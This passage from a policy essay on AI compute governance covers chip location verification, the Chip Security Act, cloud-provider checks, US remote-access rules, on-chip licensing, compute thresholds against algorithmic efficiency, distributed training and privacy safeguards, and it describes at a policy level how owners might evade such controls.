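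A ping also cannot locate a chip that is offline. Smugglers have good reason to keep a chip from replying, so the usual sign of diversion will be a chip that doesn't reply. IAPS considers this suspicious, particularly when the chip has reported before. It also suggests watching for a lasting change in a chip's usual delay, an idea it credits to Heim. But chips also stop replying when they break or sit in a warehouse, and delays change when a network operator reroutes traffic, so someone still has to visit the site to find out what happened.

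Even so, a chip's failure to reply could help investigators. While Megaspeed was still buying chips, a registry and regular pings could have given Nvidia or BIS the serial numbers of the roughly 50,000 missing from its sites and the approximate time each last replied.

The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract the key, after which a reply would no longer prove where the chip is. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware, and their prototype recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy. But their tests were small, and a working system would have to distinguish among millions of chips.

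CSET researchers believe discussions of location verification have given too little attention to its shortcomings, but they still expect it to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra cost could deter some smuggling, but that no one can know exactly how much.

### What it would cost

The alternative to pings is to send inspectors. CSET compared the two by simulating more than 10 million scenarios across a very wide range of assumptions, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, though a simulation cannot show how many chips either method would catch in practice. CSET recommends pings for routine checks and inspections to follow up on leads.

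IAPS estimated in 2024 that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The IAPS figure covers only software that checks whether chips have reached restricted countries, whereas CSET has in mind a larger programme with physical inspections and an independent operator for the servers. IAPS may well be right about the software, but the servers will produce leads faster than BIS can investigate them unless BIS also gets more inspectors.

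CSET also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. For the servers, CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when it reports on them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. Under its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce must, within a year of enactment, require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to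 verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible at enactment.

Under the committee's text, inspections and company attestations would count as well as pings, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. An attestation is only the company's word, so the strength of the law would depend heavily on that decision. CSET recommends a trial period in which companies could choose any method that meets all four criteria, after which BIS would decide whether to mandate one.

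Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman also notes that some deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version. If the bill passes this December, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. The requirement would also miss chips that smugglers have already taken into China, unless someone exports or transfers them again.

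The bill limits what the government can demand. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports it, points to a clause saying the bill does not require a kill switch (which would disable a chip remotely) or geofencing (which would stop it from working in certain places). The group also says location data would go to companies, which would alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This arrangement addresses some of the fears about surveillance, but it leaves much of the checking to the companies whose conflict of interest worries CSET.

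The Act's final wording may still differ from the committee's version. Faisal reported on 4 December 2026 that the text of the defence bill, which is due to include the Act, could appear within days.

### Nvidia's position

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

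Nvidia's own products are better evidence that tracking is feasible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. At first the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool assesses location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it uses the same kind of evidence as a ping.

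Three days later, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of any diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts that remark with the open sale of H100s at a market in Shenzhen.

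Nvidia's announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but the company has not published results showing how well its tool works against a dishonest owner. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, at most about 1% of the AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The new requirement would have applied to a cloud company like Megaspeed, but it does not cover the server makers, distributors and resellers that handle chips earlier in the supply chain.

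## Controlling how chips are used, and how far compute limits AI capability

A company that cannot buy AI chips can often rent them. The customer sends code and data over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The chips would also pass any location check. To control this kind of use, a government has to work through the company that operates the chips or through the chips themselves.

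### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers adopt the kind of checks banks use against money laundering: identify customers, keep records, check suspicious activity and cut off those who break the rules. To bill customers, providers already collect much of the information this would take: who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. They can estimate how much computation a customer has used from those figures and the speed of the chips.

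Providers can probably also recognise the type of work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, whereas the load from inference rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues consider both estimates feasible for large workloads. But providers cannot normally see a customer's code or data, so they cannot tell what a model is learning or whether its developer ran a required safety test. Confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a workload and signs a statement of what ran, might eventually let customers prove such things without revealing their code or data.

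The 2023 US executive order would have required compute providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending these requirements to domestic customers developing frontier AI. A provider would compare what a developer told the government with its own records, and could refuse to supply compute for a large training run until the developer had notified the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

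A developer could evade such checks by splitting its work among several providers, each of which would see only its own share. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form, so that someone can add the shares together. Companies such as Google and Meta pose a harder problem because they run their own data centres. The proposal covers them, but their records are not an independent check, since the provider and the customer are the same company. Customers can also move abroad, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

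### The US limit on rented chips

The United States began regulating remote access to chips in stages. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200-class chips requires exporters applying for a licence to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A Chinese buyer that rents out its chips must also screen its customers (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

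The November rule goes much further. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

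The rule also applies to operators that bought their chips for other customers, who need a licence before they give Chinese companies more than the permitted amount. Operators that were already exceeding that amount when the rule took effect on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are networked to work as one. A Chinese developer could still rent 750 chips from each of 40 unconnected companies, and those companies might not know about the other rentals. Training one model on all 30,000 chips would be awkward, and might make the sites "linked" under the rule. Inference is much easier to divide, because each copy of a model can run separately. The limit therefore does more to stop a large training run than to stop a Chinese company from serving its models on American chips.

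BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. A social media company may also train language models, and a provider that cannot see the company's code would struggle to confirm which it is running. Much will depend on how BIS interprets "knowledge", and on whether providers give it enough information to notice when one customer is using many of them.

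### Functions built into the chip

In 2021 Heim asked whether anyone could switch computing hardware off remotely. A provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips by closing the account. But for chips that someone else owns and operates, nobody has publicly demonstrated a remote switch that a determined owner could not bypass.

The simplest design is a chip that shuts down on command, but its owner can disconnect it from the network so that the command never arrives. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to keep running at full speed. A regulator issues a signed licence for a particular chip and a fixed amount of use. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and slows or stops when the licence runs out, even if the owner has disconnected it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*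 (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent licence checks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them.

Other designs would report how chips are used or limit the scale of that use. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training history that accounts for the snapshots. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on the connections between chips, which would make it harder to combine chips from many small purchases into one large cluster.

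Only a few of the components are on sale:

| Function | Stage | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed proof of the software a chip is running | On sale since the H100 | Extract the secret keys |
| Slowing one type of workload | Sold in consumer graphics cards in 2021 | Alter the software or disguise the workload |
| Safety tests inside protected hardware | Prototype | Test one model and deploy another |
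| Snapshots for inspectors | Proposed | Train on chips without the function |
| Licences that run out | Proposed | Tamper with the check or steal the signing key |
| Limits on connections between chips | Proposed | Use training methods that need little communication |

Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining on its consumer graphics cards is a discouraging precedent for controlling how chips are used. In 2021 it began selling cards that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed, so that more of them would go to gamers. Nvidia soon released a test driver that lifted the limit by mistake, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash published software that removed it. An AI chip could have stronger protection, but its attackers might include governments. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that secrets could be extracted from protected Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment,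 and that the attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing. The attack requires physical access, which the owner of a smuggled chip has.

Nvidia objects to such functions on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for investigators that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Days before the post, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, so even suspicion of a hidden switch can reduce sales.

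The objection is strong against any design in which one secret controls every chip, because a thief could use that secret to shut down data centres around the world. It is much weaker against a chip that only signs a statement about its software, since nobody can use that function to stop the chip. Sastry and colleagues also discuss multiparty control, which would require several parties to approve a risky training run. That would make a single stolen key less dangerous, but it would also give each party a veto. None of these designs would affect the 20 million AI chips already in use, so even a successful one would take years to cover most of the world's compute.

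### Thresholds and algorithmic efficiency

Controls on chips matter only if the chips limit what a developer can build. Compute thresholds rest on the same assumption. Besides its general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2023 executive order set a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Such thresholds give regulators an easy way to decide, before anyone has tested a model, whether it deserves scrutiny, but they don't cap its capability.

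Its weakness is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which Ho et al. (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put at about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, a run that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Applied to the earlier example of 32,000 chips running for 90 days, with no improvement in the chips and no change in rental prices, this gives:

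| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100-class chips | Server power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 41 MW | $390 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 6.8 MW | $65 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 1.1 MW | $11 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 MW | $1.8 million |

On these figures, within ten months the run drops below the size that satellites reliably find, and after about 15 months it drops below the EU threshold. In a little over two years it would fit within the 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent from one data centre under the November rule. The sixfold rate is an estimate and could change, but even at threefold a year the run would fall below all three limits in well under four years.

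California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than that. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ instead.

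David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. This need not contradict Kaplan, whose word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models being well above 10²⁶ FLOP.

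In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some plans to slow AI would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody outside the company can check that guess, but he is right to focus on dangerous capabilities, because an agreement could still work if ordinary models took little compute to train and dangerous ones took much more.

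Regulators could use a measure other than compute, but the alternatives also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model. Both require access to the model, whereas an outsider can at least estimate compute by counting chips.

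### Why having more chips still helps

Better algorithms are also available to the developers with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets every developer get more from its compute. Suppose one developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP and another 10²⁴. If efficiency improves sixfold a year for both, the first still has a hundred times as much effective compute, and the second needs about two years and seven months to match what the first can do today, by which time the first will have advanced further.

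The gap could even widen. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. To the extent that real techniques behave this way, the table above makes small-scale evasion look easier than it would be.

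Whether this reply is reassuring depends on the control's purpose. An export control aims to keep one country ahead of another, and a lasting ratio of a hundred to one achieves that. A treaty meant to stop anyone from building a particular dangerous system only delays its construction, though the leading developers could use the time to study the danger and prepare defences.

Compute also matters for finding better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same labour and a tenth of the research compute, a developer would progress at 0.1^0.45 ≈ 35% of the speed. The real slowdown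 could be larger, because AI systems now do part of the labour and they also run on chips.

The evaluator METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts that share below half and concludes that this favours rules restricting research compute. The estimate relies on assumed exponents, but the conclusion fits what Kaplan describes. A limit on a developer's total number of chips would affect all of this research, whereas a threshold on single training runs misses most of it.

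### Training on scattered chips

A developer with enough chips might still evade a treaty by hiding them. It would have to spread them across many small clusters joined by ordinary internet connections, whereas Meta's buildings are large and well connected.

The usual approach is to communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues trained separate copies of a small language model on eight groups of processors, which ran for hundreds of steps at a time and then pooled only the net change in each copy. This worked as well as constant synchronisation and needed 500 times less communication. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents. The standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token of training text puts the run at about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth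 of 10²⁶.

Two years of progress have probably narrowed that gap. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency also make it matter less, because each year a scattered training run of a given size produces a more capable model. The method is less of a threat to export controls than to controls that depend on fast connections, such as built-in limits on networking and the part of the November rule that counts linked data centres together.

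### Privacy, concentrated power and safeguards

Making these controls more effective also gives someone more power over other people's computing. Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls could threaten personal privacy and leak commercial and strategic information. Several of the biggest providers develop or invest in AI themselves, and their usage records could reveal when a rival is about to finish a large model. Heim and colleagues would have regulators routinely receive only broad usage data, and get the details only for enforcement or legal proceedings.

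Sastry and colleagues also fear that compute governance could concentrate power. Whoever can grant or refuse compute can decide who gets to build advanced AI, and might use that to protect favoured companies or punish critics. They propose five safeguards:

- exclude small-scale AI computing and computing unrelated to AI
- develop and use technology that protects privacy
- use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs
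- review regularly which technologies the controls cover
- give those affected substantive and procedural protections

The third would rule out using these controls for ordinary harms that existing law can deal with afterwards, such as discrimination by a biased hiring tool. The last matters most for remote enforcement, because an owner whose chip stops working needs a way to appeal before their business fails.

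As algorithms become more efficient, the first safeguard comes into conflict with the purpose of the controls. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a run whose compute costs $390 million to rent today would cost $1.8 million in three years, which a university department or a small company could afford. To keep that capability under supervision, a regulator would have to monitor thousands of organisations that the safeguard is meant to exempt. If it keeps the exemption, it will have to rely on other defences against what those organisations can build.
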